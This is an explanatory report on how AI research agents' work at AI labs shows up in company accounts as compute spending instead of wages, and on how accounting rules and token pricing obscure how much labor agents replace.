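# AI research agents in lab accounts: labor recorded as compute spending

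## Why work done by AI agents appears as compute spending

Companies that develop large AI models spend their research budgets mostly on staff and on compute, the industry's term for computing capacity (chips, servers, electricity and rented cloud machines). For years, researchers designed experiments, wrote the code and interpreted the results, while the machines ran the code. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now do part of the researchers' work. When an agent writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written, the company pays for chip time instead of wages and records the cost as compute spending.

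Research automation, the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development that people did before, can therefore lower the share of research money that goes to staff. A company can also lower that share without automating anything, by running larger experiments. Outsiders have reason to care which happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation could speed up AI progress and leave fewer people in a position to oversee it, and that companies and governments have little data on how far it has gone.

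### What an agent does and what it uses up

An agent combines a language model with software that runs the model's commands. The model reads an instruction and some files, then writes a command. The software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This loop can continue for minutes or many hours.

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging the code), running them, and analyzing the results. Agents contribute to all four, but very unevenly, and their earliest major progress was in coding. In the running stage, an agent can launch a job, watch it for signs of failure and troubleshoot it, though in March 2026 Chan and colleagues still found little data on how well this worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of its researchers'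 agents by type of work and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, described one such task in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He wanted to run a one-off experiment in an unfamiliar part of the company's code. OpenAI's Codex agent searched the relevant chat channels, read the discussions, fetched the experimental versions of the code that colleagues had mentioned and picked out the useful changes. It wrote notes with links to its sources, then set up the experiment and chose many of its settings. A junior colleague could have spent days on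 this. The title of D'Oosterlinck's post puts the cost of working this way at $10,000, all of which was spent on computing.

Agents use tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Chips process every token, and the company either owns or rents those chips. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, posted a bill for this kind of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, about 100 Codex agents working on Steinberger's open-source project used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, at a price of $1,305,088.81. That is roughly 200 million tokens and $435 per agent per day. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens, probably because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step. OpenAI covered the bill and treated it as a research investment. The dollar figure is what a customer would have paid, which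 may be far from what the chips cost OpenAI to run, and a software project with no budget limit is hardly a typical research job. Even so, a month of programming by about 100 agents produced a computing charge and no payroll entry.

Such spending has become routine. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, at list prices, in October.

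### Four kinds of research spending

For the purpose of judging automation, a lab's research spending falls into four parts.

| Part | What the money buys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The working time of researchers and engineers | An engineer repairs a faulty data pipeline |
| Experiments | Compute for testing ideas | A team trains two small models to compare their designs |
| Final training runs | Compute for training the models that the company releases | The run that produced GPT-4.5 |
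| Agent inference | Compute for work that a staff member would otherwise do | An agent repairs the faulty data pipeline |

The first and last rows describe the same job, and only the last belongs to compute.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Labs do a great deal of inference internally, and only some of it replaces labor. Suppose an agent writes a test for a new model, and the test then puts ten thousand questions to that model. Writing the test is agent inference, since an engineer would otherwise have done it. The model's answers are experimental inference, because they are part of the experiment and no employee would have written them. Experimental inference also includes generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) and the trial attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.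 The term "experiment compute" covers experimental inference and the exploratory and final training runs, but not agent inference.

Final training runs should have their own row because they are the part of research compute spending that outsiders can estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of training three companies' released models with each company's spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public. The error bars are wide, but all three companies spent most of their research compute money on something other than final runs.

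That remainder includes agent inference without showing it separately. Denain and Wu calculate the remainder by subtraction, so it also includes scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and any other research the company ran on its chips. In 2024 agents probably accounted for too little of it to matter. If agents ran all day beside every researcher, the same subtraction would count their work as experimentation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) need separate figures to measure how strongly AI speeds up its own development. They calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending, so they need the shares for human researchers, experimental compute and inference for research. They cite estimates for the first two, including the OpenAI figure for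 2024. Their table lists "No data available" for inference for research, and they ask the labs to publish this figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly meets this request, since it reports on three things, including the allocation of compute.

Ordinary accounts are even less detailed, because bookkeepers classify an expense by what the company bought, and a company buys chip time in the same way whether an experiment or an agent will use it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects figures on AI companies, could sort the published expenses of MiniMax and Z.ai into only four categories: research compute ($142 million for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025), other compute ($38 million), staff ($48 million) and everything else ($86 million). None of these categories shows spending on agents separately, and the staff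 figure covers the whole company, not just its researchers. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports and could not separate even staff from other costs. The compute figure can also be incomplete. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's consists of fees paid to outside providers and omits the hardware that Z.ai owns.

### The staff share and the capital share

Two ratios summarize such accounts. The staff share compares people with machines and ignores everything else:

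staff share = staff cost ÷ (staff cost + research compute)

The capital share puts compute over the entire research budget. Chan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and at Oxford, proposed it in March 2026 as the thirteenth of fourteen measures of automation:

capital share = research compute ÷ (staff cost + research compute + other research costs) × 100

Economists use "capital" to mean equipment as opposed to labor, and here it includes rented machines. If a team spends $5 million a year on staff, $15 million on compute and $5 million on other things, such as licensed data, its staff share is 25% ($5 million of the $20 million spent on staff and compute) and its capital share is 60% ($15 million of the $25 million total). If the other costs double, the capital share drops to 50% and the staff share stays at 25%, although spending on staff and compute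 hasn't changed. An analyst who switches from one ratio to the other partway through a series can therefore create a false trend.

Chan and colleagues expect the capital share to rise with automation because, as AI systems take over work that people did, money that would have gone to wages goes to the compute that runs those systems. They also rate the measure as highly feasible, since companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and separating compute from labor is straightforward accounting. The separation is easy only because it is based on what the company bought. Accountants don't need to know what the compute was used for, so the separation can't show whether the compute replaced any labor.

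The paper acknowledges that a rising capital share could also come from larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste. If the example team adds $10 million of experiments, its capital share rises from 60% to 71%, with every researcher doing the same job as before. If a chip shortage instead raises the price of its compute by a third, the share rises to 67% and the team gets no additional computing. Waste also raises the share, because a chip that sits idle after a crashed job costs as much per hour as a busy one. Denain and Wu point out that research inherently involves a lot of this, through waiting between runs, failed jobs, and debugging.

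The measure can also hide a real increase in agent work, because cheaper chips and higher pay both push the capital share down. In discussing headcount, Chan and colleagues observe that human labor may become more valuable as automation advances, as long as some necessary part of the work still depends on people, and that a company might then keep its researchers or hire more. Such a lab could hand most of its coding to agents and still report a steady staff share.

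Both explanations can be true at once. An agent that writes experiments quickly gives a lab more experiments to run, and these need their own chips. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as Codex use widened, but the company notes that its available compute also grew a great deal over the same period. Automation may therefore account for some of the growth in experiment compute, even though none of that compute is used to run agents. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of compute by use, which would at least separate spending on inference from spending on training.

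### A team that hires no one

Suppose the example team has ten people who cost $500,000 each, and neither the team nor its pay changes over the next year. Agents take over more than half of the coding, and the researchers use the time to plan experiments and check the agents' work. Running the agents costs $1 million. At the end of the year, staff spending is still $5 million, while compute spending has risen from $15 million to $16 million. The staff share has fallen from 25% to 23.8%, and the capital share has risen from 60% to 61.5%.

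A second team starts from the same position but keeps writing its own code and spends an additional $1 million on larger experiments. Its ledger shows the same amounts as the first team's.

The first team may have saved far more than the agents cost. Without them it might have needed five more engineers, at $2.5 million a year, but accounts don't record people a company didn't hire. Something similar has happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions and turned to improving its systems. Its members stayed on the payroll to do other work, and the company now pays for chip time to provide the help they used to give.

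To tell the two example teams apart, an analyst would have to know which jobs the additional $1 million of compute ran.

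## How an agent's work passes through a company's accounts

Employees can often find out which jobs the compute ran by checking the machines' logs. Those details are lost at several points before the accounts are published, so readers of the accounts can't find them. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to repair a faulty data pipeline and then start a training run on the repaired data. The agent works for three hours and uses $40 of chip time. The training run costs $20,000.

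### From the request to the cost of the chips

Each time the agent calls the model, the company's servers can log the engineer's account, the time and the number of tokens. The agent's software can also save every command. Together these records contain more information than any later record. A colleague could use them to see that the agent repaired a pipeline and to estimate how long an engineer would have needed.

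Pricing the session is harder because a chip that serves a language model usually handles requests from many users at once. To arrive at the $40, the company would have to work out what a group of chips costs per hour, or per million tokens, and charge the session for its portion. A company that doesn't bill its departments for internal use has little reason to do this, and financial accounting, which starts with the chips, doesn't require it.

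If the company owns the chips, it spreads their price over the years it expects to use them and records part of it each year as depreciation. It pays separately for electricity and for the technicians who run the data center. If it leases the chips, it records the cost of the lease. If it rents capacity as a cloud service, a single bill covers the supplier's chips, electricity, technicians and profit. A company that moves from rented machines to its own may therefore add technicians to its payroll, which raises its staff costs even though the amount of human work is the same.

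Large developers combine these arrangements. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces Anthropic's arrangements through its suppliers' records. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-center clusters, under a cloud agreement through May 2029. TeraWulf has agreed to lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus for twenty years. A separate financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The same agent session could produce a cloud fee or a lease cost, depending on which machines run it.

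A single session doesn't change most of these costs. A chip that cost $30,000 and lasts five years produces $6,000 of depreciation a year, however much anyone uses it. A fixed monthly fee doesn't depend on use either. Only electricity and pay-as-you-go cloud bills rise with use. When a company with spare chips gives its researchers agents, its compute spending may hardly change at first. Spending rises later, when the company runs short of chips and orders more. Customers, experiments and agents all use the same machines by then, so even the company may be unable to tell which of them made the order necessary.

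At this point the ledger lists a supplier, an amount and a type of purchase. The supplier's name is little help in working out how the compute was used. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That total doesn't separate chips used to answer customers from those used to run researchers' agents.

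### Dividing the chips between customers and research

Companies usually present their expenses by function, or what the money was for. The typical lines are cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers), research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration. Companies have to divide the cost of shared chips among these lines. The cost of the pipeline repair goes to research because the engineer works in research. It would go to cost of revenue if someone in customer support had used the same agent, and to administration if a company lawyer had.

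Each of these lines already mixes spending on people and machines. Cost of revenue at Unity Software, which makes tools for game developers, consists mainly of hosting, support staff pay, payment fees, licenses and a portion of shared costs such as IT and security, according to the filing reproduced by CapEdge. It also includes depreciation and the cost of software the company built earlier. A reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it is wages.

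Accountants divide a shared cost on some basis, such as chip-hours, tokens or the number of employees. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, suggests splitting the cost of shared computers by the number of research personnel who use them relative to all personnel, or by a calculation the organization has already made for its own purposes. Headcount is a reasonable basis when everyone uses the computers about equally, but it can be badly wrong for agents. If researchers are a tenth of the employees but run four fifths of the agents, a headcount basis charges most of their agents' cost to other departments, and research compute is understated.

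A company needs enough chips to serve customers at the busiest hours, and it can run research agents on them when demand is lower. It must then decide how much of the chips' cost to record as research. If it charges by the hour, research bears a large part of the depreciation. If it reasons that it bought the chips for customers and would have them anyway, research bears only the additional electricity cost. ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research costs, counts depreciation of equipment used in research as a research cost and calls for a reasonable allocation of indirect costs. That favors charging by the hour but lets the company choose the percentage.

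How a company accounts for idle chips can matter more than the agents themselves. Suppose a company's chips cost $100 million a year. Customers use 60% of the capacity, experiments use 25%, agents use 5%, and 10% is idle. Research staff cost $20 million.

| Where the company puts the idle capacity | Research compute | Staff share |
|---|---|---|
| All in cost of revenue | $30 million | 40.0% |
| Spread in proportion to use | $33.3 million | 37.5% |
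| All in research, as a reserve for experiments | $40 million | 33.3% |

The choice of method changes the staff share by almost seven points. Removing the agents' $5 million from the first row would change it by only 4.4 points, to 44.4%. If a company switches methods between two years, an outsider could easily mistake the change in staff share for automation.

### What the money bought and what it was for

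An expense also has a nature, which is what the company got for its money. FASB, the board that sets US accounting standards, gives salaries, rent, utilities and depreciation as examples in its rule *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024). The engineer's repair of a pipeline and the agent's repair are both research by function, but the engineer's is salary by nature and the agent's is depreciation or a service fee.

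An income statement that classifies expenses by function combines research spending on wages and chips, so it doesn't show when a company substitutes one for the other. A statement that classifies expenses by nature separates wages from chips, but it combines the chips used for research with those that serve customers. Calculating the staff share requires both classifications at once, because it counts only the research portion of spending on wages and chips.

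US company accounts have long shown little about an expense beyond its function, such as research. ASC 730 requires companies to expense research costs as they arise and disclose the total. But companies record equipment that has other uses, such as AI chips, as an asset and depreciate it. The published total combines the depreciation of those chips with salaries, contractors' fees and overhead.

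FASB's new rule, ASU 2024-03, requires companies to disclose some expenses by nature. In the notes to its accounts, a company must break down each expense line that contains any of five categories: purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and depletion of oil, gas and other natural resources. The rule applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly accounts a year later. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first required annual table will cover 2027 and appear in early 2028.

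The rule covers public companies and, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, private companies that are going public. Anthropic joined the second group in October, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to sell shares to the public. A company may apply the rule to earlier years but doesn't have to. If it starts with 2027, readers will have no comparable table for 2024 to 2026, the years in which agents took over much of the coding. They also won't be able to see a year-on-year change until the accounts for 2028 come out.

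Staff cost will be much easier to see. Employee compensation includes wages, bonuses, benefits and share awards, so a company that grants shares at a higher valuation can report a higher staff cost for the same work. A company can't record the cost of an agent as employee compensation, because that category covers what the company gives employees for their service, and FASB defines an employee as an individual in an employment relationship.

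Compute has no category of its own. Where a company records it depends on how the company obtained the chips, as Deloitte's answers on leases and "other" expenses show.

| How the company gets its chips | What it records | Where the cost appears when it splits up research expense |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them | Depreciation, plus electricity | Depreciation, alongside that of other research equipment; electricity under "other" |
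| Leases them on terms that resemble a purchase (a finance lease) | Amortization, plus interest | Depreciation or intangible amortization; the interest usually outside research expense |
| Leases them on other terms (an operating lease) | Lease cost | A separate row if the company's entire operating lease cost falls under research; otherwise "other" |
| Rents capacity as a cloud service | Service fees | "Other" |

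The condition in the third row excludes most labs that lease chips for both customers and researchers, because their lease cost falls under at least two lines. The company must describe what "other" consists of, but it doesn't have to give an amount for each item. The published amounts don't have to come from individual transactions, because the rule allows reasonable estimates.

Suppose a lab's table splits $80 million of research expense into $20 million of employee compensation, $12 million of depreciation and $48 million of "other", which the lab describes as cloud services, utilities, licensed data and contractors. If all the depreciation is on chips and "other" contains no compute, staff account for 62.5% of the combined spending on staff and compute. If everything except staff is compute, they account for 25%. An AI lab's true share is probably closer to 25%, but the table alone can't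 narrow the range, and it has no information about agents.

### Companies listed in Hong Kong

MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose spending Epoch AI analyzed, are listed in Hong Kong, where companies generally report under international standards (IFRS) or Hong Kong's nearly identical ones. Under IAS 1, the standard for presenting accounts, a company that presents expenses by function must also disclose its total depreciation and amortization and its total employee benefits. The employee benefits total combines researchers with sales staff. IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years beginning in 2027 or later, and it requires the company to state how much of each total is in each operating expense line.

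From 2027, annual accounts under both systems should show staff costs within research spending. The staff figures should also be fairly comparable, because FASB kept its definition of compensation broadly in line with the one in IAS 19, the international standard on employee benefits.

The compute figures will be less comparable. International rules treat most leases longer than a year much as US rules treat finance leases, so a Chinese lab that leases servers reports depreciation and interest where an American lab may report lease cost. If an analyst counts only depreciation as compute, the Chinese lab will seem to spend more on machines. Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, a company must expense research but record development as an asset once the project meets certain conditions, such as technical feasibility. US rules require companies to expense most development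 apart from software. Neither system requires companies to report a figure for compute, though MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs.

### Wages that become software

Software is the main US exception. When engineers build a program that the company will use itself or offer over the internet, the company may have to capitalize their wages. It then records the wages as an asset and expenses them over the following years, instead of including them in that year's staff cost.

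The ten-person team in the earlier example has $5 million of staff cost and $15 million of compute. If two of its engineers spend the year on software of this kind, $1 million of wages moves to the balance sheet and the reported staff share falls from 25% to 21.1%. Spending $1 million on agents lowered the share only to 23.8%. The company expenses the wages in later years as amortization, and Deloitte notes that it doesn't have to disclose that the asset consisted of pay.

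How often a company capitalizes pay depends on the work. Under a revised US rule, ASU 2025-06, capitalization begins once management has approved and funded the project and will probably complete it, as CLA's *What ASU 2025-06 Changes for Internal-Use Software Accounting* (2026) explains. The company can't capitalize anything while there is significant uncertainty about the development. IAS Plus, an accounting reference site, quotes the two signs of such uncertainty: novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet settled, and performance requirements that the company has not identified or keeps substantially revising. A new training method would normally show both signs, so the pay of the people who invent it stays in research expense. A billing system or an internal dashboard could show neither, in which case the company could capitalize the pay of the people who build it.

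The revised rule takes effect for financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier, according to Quantify's *ASU 2025-06*. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* quotes the board's expectation that companies will capitalize less of the software they deliver through the cloud, which is how AI companies deliver much of theirs. A company that had been capitalizing the wages spent on developing this software would instead expense them as they were incurred, so its staff share could rise around 2028 even if its employees worked the same way as before.

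The accounting is less clear when an agent builds the software. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the revision didn't change which types of cost a company can capitalize. Maintenance doesn't qualify, so the company would expense the pipeline repair whoever did it. For a new program, the company can capitalize outside services and the pay of employees who work on it directly, but not overhead. An agent running on the company's own chips doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If accountants treat its chip time as overhead, replacing an engineer with an agent adds to this year's compute expense but leaves reported staff cost unchanged, because the engineer's wages would have been capitalized instead of included in staff cost.

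### Agents from another company, and agents that start experiments

A lab can also buy its agents from another developer. It then receives an invoice for a software subscription or for tokens, at a price that includes the seller's margin. An analyst who counts compute as chips plus cloud rental may leave this invoice out. If the ten-person team buys its $1 million of agent work this way, the staff share stays at 25% if the analyst files the invoice under software, but falls to 23.8% if it is filed under compute. The seller records the chip time used for the lab's research as cost of revenue, because the lab is its customer.

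In the example session, the agent also started a training run that cost $20,000, 500 times as much as the agent's own work. A company that labels compute by who launched the job would record the full $20,040 as agent activity, while one that labels it by project would record it all as experiments. Only the $40 spent on the agent's own work replaced labor, since an engineer who repaired the pipeline by hand would have started the same training run.

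That reasoning works less well when the agent changes how the job gets done. For example, the agent might find the fault by running twenty small trials when an experienced engineer would have spotted it by reading the code. The trials are experiments in form, but the company paid for them instead of the engineer's attention. The company can identify the trials and their cost from its logs, but someone still has to judge how the engineer would have worked before deciding whether the trials replaced labor.

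### Contractors left the wage line first

Companies were moving research work out of the wage line by hiring contractors long before they had agents. If the ten-person team replaces two employees with contractors at the same price, people still do all the work, but the staff share falls to 21.1% because the contractors' fees count as neither staff cost nor compute. A staff share can therefore fall because of outsourcing, as well as automation or larger experiments.

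When FASB wrote its rule on employee compensation, some companies asked to include contract labor because their managers think of the workforce as a whole. Investors wanted a separate figure to compare companies. The board excluded contract labor from the required amount but lets companies report it separately. Deloitte gives the extreme example of a subsidiary whose staff are all employed by its parent company. The subsidiary pays for their salaries and benefits, but its own employee compensation is zero.

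The OECD's manual divides the cost of research done inside an organization into labor costs, other current costs and capital spending. The cost of outsiders who work as part of the organization's own research team goes under other current costs, in a subcategory called external R&D personnel. If an outside firm delivers a separate research project under contract, the buyer does not count the fee as internal research spending. The manual doesn't discuss AI agents, but its rules for equipment and services indicate where an agent's costs would go.

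| Who or what does the work | Category in the manual |
|---|---|
| An employed researcher | Labor costs |
| A contractor within the research team | Other current costs, external R&D personnel |
| An outside firm with its own research project | Excluded from internal research; recorded as funding for outside research |
| An agent on rented or leased chips | Other current costs |
| An agent on chips that the company bought | Capital spending, in the year of purchase |

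The last row makes these statistics hard to combine with company accounts. Suppose a lab pays its researchers $60 million a year, buys $300 million of research chips that last five years, and buys no other compute in that time. Its accounts show $60 million of depreciation each year, so the staff share is 50% throughout. The manual excludes depreciation and counts the whole purchase at once, so a staff share based on its categories would be 16.7% in the first year and 100% in the next four.

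The manual also counts the staff of a central computer department that supports researchers under other current costs rather than labor costs, so a lab's data-center engineers could fall into the same broad category as its cloud bills.

The manual recommends that organizations record how many external personnel, such as contractors, they use and the full-time equivalent of their work, separately from employees. An analyst can then add the contractors back to the workforce. Agents have no such entry, and their cost is harder to recover from the total because a cloud bill may pay for an agent's work, a training run or both, while a contractor's fee pays mostly for someone's time.

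## What price to put on agent work

After a company identifies its agents' sessions in its logs, it still has to put a price on them. A researcher whose agents use $600 of inference a day at list price, roughly the median at OpenAI in August 2026, would use $150,000 of inference over 250 working days. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or about $300,000 a year. The agents' inference is priced at half that, but $150,000 is what a customer would have paid, and the company may have paid much less. Neither the list price nor the company's own cost measures how much of a junior researcher's work the agents did.

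The year's work has at least four possible values.

| Valuation | Question it answers | Value of the year's work |
|---|---|---|
| List price | What would a customer have paid? | $150,000 |
| The company's own cost | How much of its spending went on this work? | $75,000, if prices are twice costs |
| Revenue forgone | What did the company lose by not selling the capacity? | $0 to $150,000 |
| Wage | What would a person have cost? | $75,000 if the agents save two hours a day, $300,000 if they do a full day's work |

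A company can publish the list-price value without revealing its costs, and outsiders can use it to compare labs. The company's own cost is the right price for the staff share, which also counts salaries at what the company pays. Revenue forgone helps explain why a lab might ration its agents even when their recorded cost is low. Only the wage measures the labor that agents replace, and it can differ greatly from the company's cost. If an engineer would have needed eight hours to repair the data pipeline in the earlier example, the agent's $40 of chip time replaced $1,200 of work.

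### One model, several list prices

The first valuation depends on which listed price is used. In June 2026, OpenAI listed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex at $1.75 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $14 per million output tokens. Another table on the same page listed it at exactly double those prices. Cached input, which the model has recently read and doesn't have to process from scratch, cost a tenth of the normal input price.

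Caching greatly lowers the price of agent work because agents keep rereading what they have already done. At the lower prices, a request with 80,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 15.4 cents if all the input is new and 4.1 cents if nine tenths of it is cached. An analyst who multiplies an agent's total tokens by the headline price could overstate the work's value at list prices almost fourfold.

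Subscriptions widen the gap. A $200 monthly subscription to Codex Pro covers about $5,000 to $6,000 of use at list prices, according to Tom's Hardware. Peter Steinberger's $1.3 million bill for a month of agent work included use of a faster, more expensive mode. Tom's Hardware calculates that without that mode, the work would have fit within about 60 subscriptions. Those would cost $12,000, less than 1% of the bill.

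### From list price to cost

An analyst converts a list-price value into the company's own cost by dividing it by the ratio of list price to cost. The next table shows the result for the example researcher and compares it with two levels of pay, METR's $300,000 and the $500,000 that each member of the ten-person team cost.

| Price ÷ cost | Company's cost for the year | As a share of $300,000 | As a share of $500,000 |
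|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5 | $100,000 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | $75,000 | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | $37,500 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | $15,000 | 5% | 3% |

At every ratio in the table, the agents cost less than the person who uses them. That was still true for the median OpenAI researcher in August, but use was growing fast. The Rundown AI reported a median of $2,400 a day for October. At that rate, every amount in the second column would be four times as large, and if prices were twice costs, a researcher's agents would cost $300,000 a year, as much as a junior colleague.

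The number of days in an annual figure also needs checking, because agents can work on weekends. OpenAI's heaviest users, those at the 90th percentile, used more than $7,000 a day in August. Tunguz annualizes this to $2.5 million, which is about right for 365 days. Over 250 working days, it would be $1.75 million.

If a company publishes its gross margin, the analyst can use it to estimate the ratio of its prices to its compute costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, so prices are twice costs at a margin of 50% and four times costs at 75%. This slightly underestimates the ratio, because some of the cost of serving customers isn't compute.

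### A lower bound from revenue and compute

Without a gross margin, an analyst can divide the company's revenue by its total compute expense. The result is usually lower than the true ratio, for two reasons. Total compute includes research and idle chips as well as the chips that serve customers, which makes the divisor too large. And many customers pay less than list price, which makes revenue too small. In symbols:

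revenue ÷ total compute ≤ revenue ÷ compute for customers ≤ list-price value of customers' use ÷ compute for customers

The analyst wants the ratio of customer use, valued at list prices, to the compute spending that serves it. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and spends $50 million on compute, of which $30 million serves customers. If customers pay 80% of list price on average, their use is worth $125 million at list prices. The ratio is then about 4.2, whereas dividing revenue by total compute spending gives only 2.

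Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's revenue at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026, down from 2.08 in the second. Sacra cautions that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, because the expense covers more than serving customers. The ratio is still useful as a lower bound on price relative to cost. If OpenAI's ratio was at least 1.72, the example researcher's $150,000 of agent work cost the company no more than about $87,000. At 2.08, the limit is about $72,000. Applying Anthropic's ratio to OpenAI is crude, but if the two companies' margins are broadly alike, it rules out the top row of the table.

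The bound also depends on researchers using similar models to customers. Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. If Fable costs only twice as much to run, its ratio of price to cost is two and a half times Sonnet's. A researcher who mostly uses Fable would then have a higher ratio than the average customer. An unreleased model may have no list price, in which case the company has to choose a stand-in. If it prices a large new model as though it were a smaller released one, the true ratio could fall below the bound.

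Discounts make the bound safer if the company values its own use at full list prices. If it applies discounts for cached input or bulk processing, the list-price value is smaller and the gap narrows. The bound could fail if customers pay extra for fast service while the company values its researchers' use at the standard rate.

The cost per token also depends on how fully the company uses its chips. A group of chips reserved for researchers and busy half the time costs about twice as much per token as one that is always busy.

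The revenue and compute figures must also cover the same sales. AI companies sell some of their models through cloud providers, and in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum expects regulators to examine whether Anthropic should record such sales as the main seller or as someone else's sales agent. If a company recorded the full price of a sale but a partner paid for the compute, the ratio of revenue to compute could be too high.

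Even a correct ratio gives an average cost, and additional work may cost more than the average. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program and $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments. The short-term compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts and made up about half of the quarter's compute expense.

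Rijo doesn't give the price difference. If short-term compute cost 50% more, it would be about 25% more expensive than the company's average, and agent work that required renting another machine would cost up to $109,000 instead of $87,000. Price cuts played a smaller part in the falling ratio. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Adding this back raises the third-quarter ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78.

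### What the company could have sold

A company with spare chips loses no revenue when a researcher runs an agent, because no customer wanted the capacity. For a company that is turning away customers who would pay full price, the same work costs $150,000 in lost sales. Most companies will be somewhere in between. For example, if a company's chips are full for eight hours out of 24 and its agents run evenly through the day, the agents displace customers a third of the time and the company loses $50,000 in sales.

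The company may also have given up little revenue by letting the agent use the capacity. If the only other customers for it were Codex Pro subscribers who use their entire allowance, the company would have earned $5,000 to $6,000 for the $150,000 of use. The right price is what the next customer in line would have paid, minus any extra cost of serving that customer instead of the agent.

Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that its capacity was scarce in the third quarter. But a company that can rent more machines doesn't have to turn customers away to run agents, so its loss is limited to the extra rent. The short-term rental price is then a better guide than forgone revenue to the cost of agent work.

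The next user might also be another researcher. On August 7, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, as researchers found other experiments to run. Where another researcher would usually use the chips instead, an hour of agent work means the company forgoes an experiment, which has no market price.

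### Why tokens and agent-hours don't measure labor

All three values so far start from the computing the agents used, so if prices fall, the bill for the same work shrinks. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of token prices that stood above $2 per million in June 2026 and at 99 cents on September 5. A lab could have doubled its use over those three months while its agent bill stayed level, and an analyst who saw only the bill might think nothing had changed.

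The cost of a task depends on more than the price per token, because a better model may need fewer tokens. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic's filing gives a saving of about 40% per task from one upgrade. With that saving, a researcher who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and delegated the same jobs would see the year's spending fall from $150,000 to $90,000, even though the agents replaced just as much labor.

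A company's costs and prices can fall at different times. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues in June that they could more than halve the cost of inference. If OpenAI applied that saving everywhere and left its prices alone, the cost of its agents' work in its accounts would fall by more than half, while the value of that work at list prices would stay the same.

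Such gaps may widen. The research firm Gartner projects that inference on a very large model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, and expects providers to keep much of the saving (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). If so, a fixed ratio of 2 would overstate the cost of agent work by more each year.

Failed attempts enlarge the bill. If an attempt costs $40 and one in four succeeds, each finished job costs $160, plus the time of whoever checks the results. If one in two succeeded, the bill would fall to $80 per job for the same work. Some spending produces nothing useful. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*).

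In 2026, some employees deliberately ran up their token use, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used, according to The Decoder. Together they used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Those tokens would be worth over $120 million at the June prices in ITPro's index and about $59 million at the September prices, but neither amount shows how many were used for useful work.

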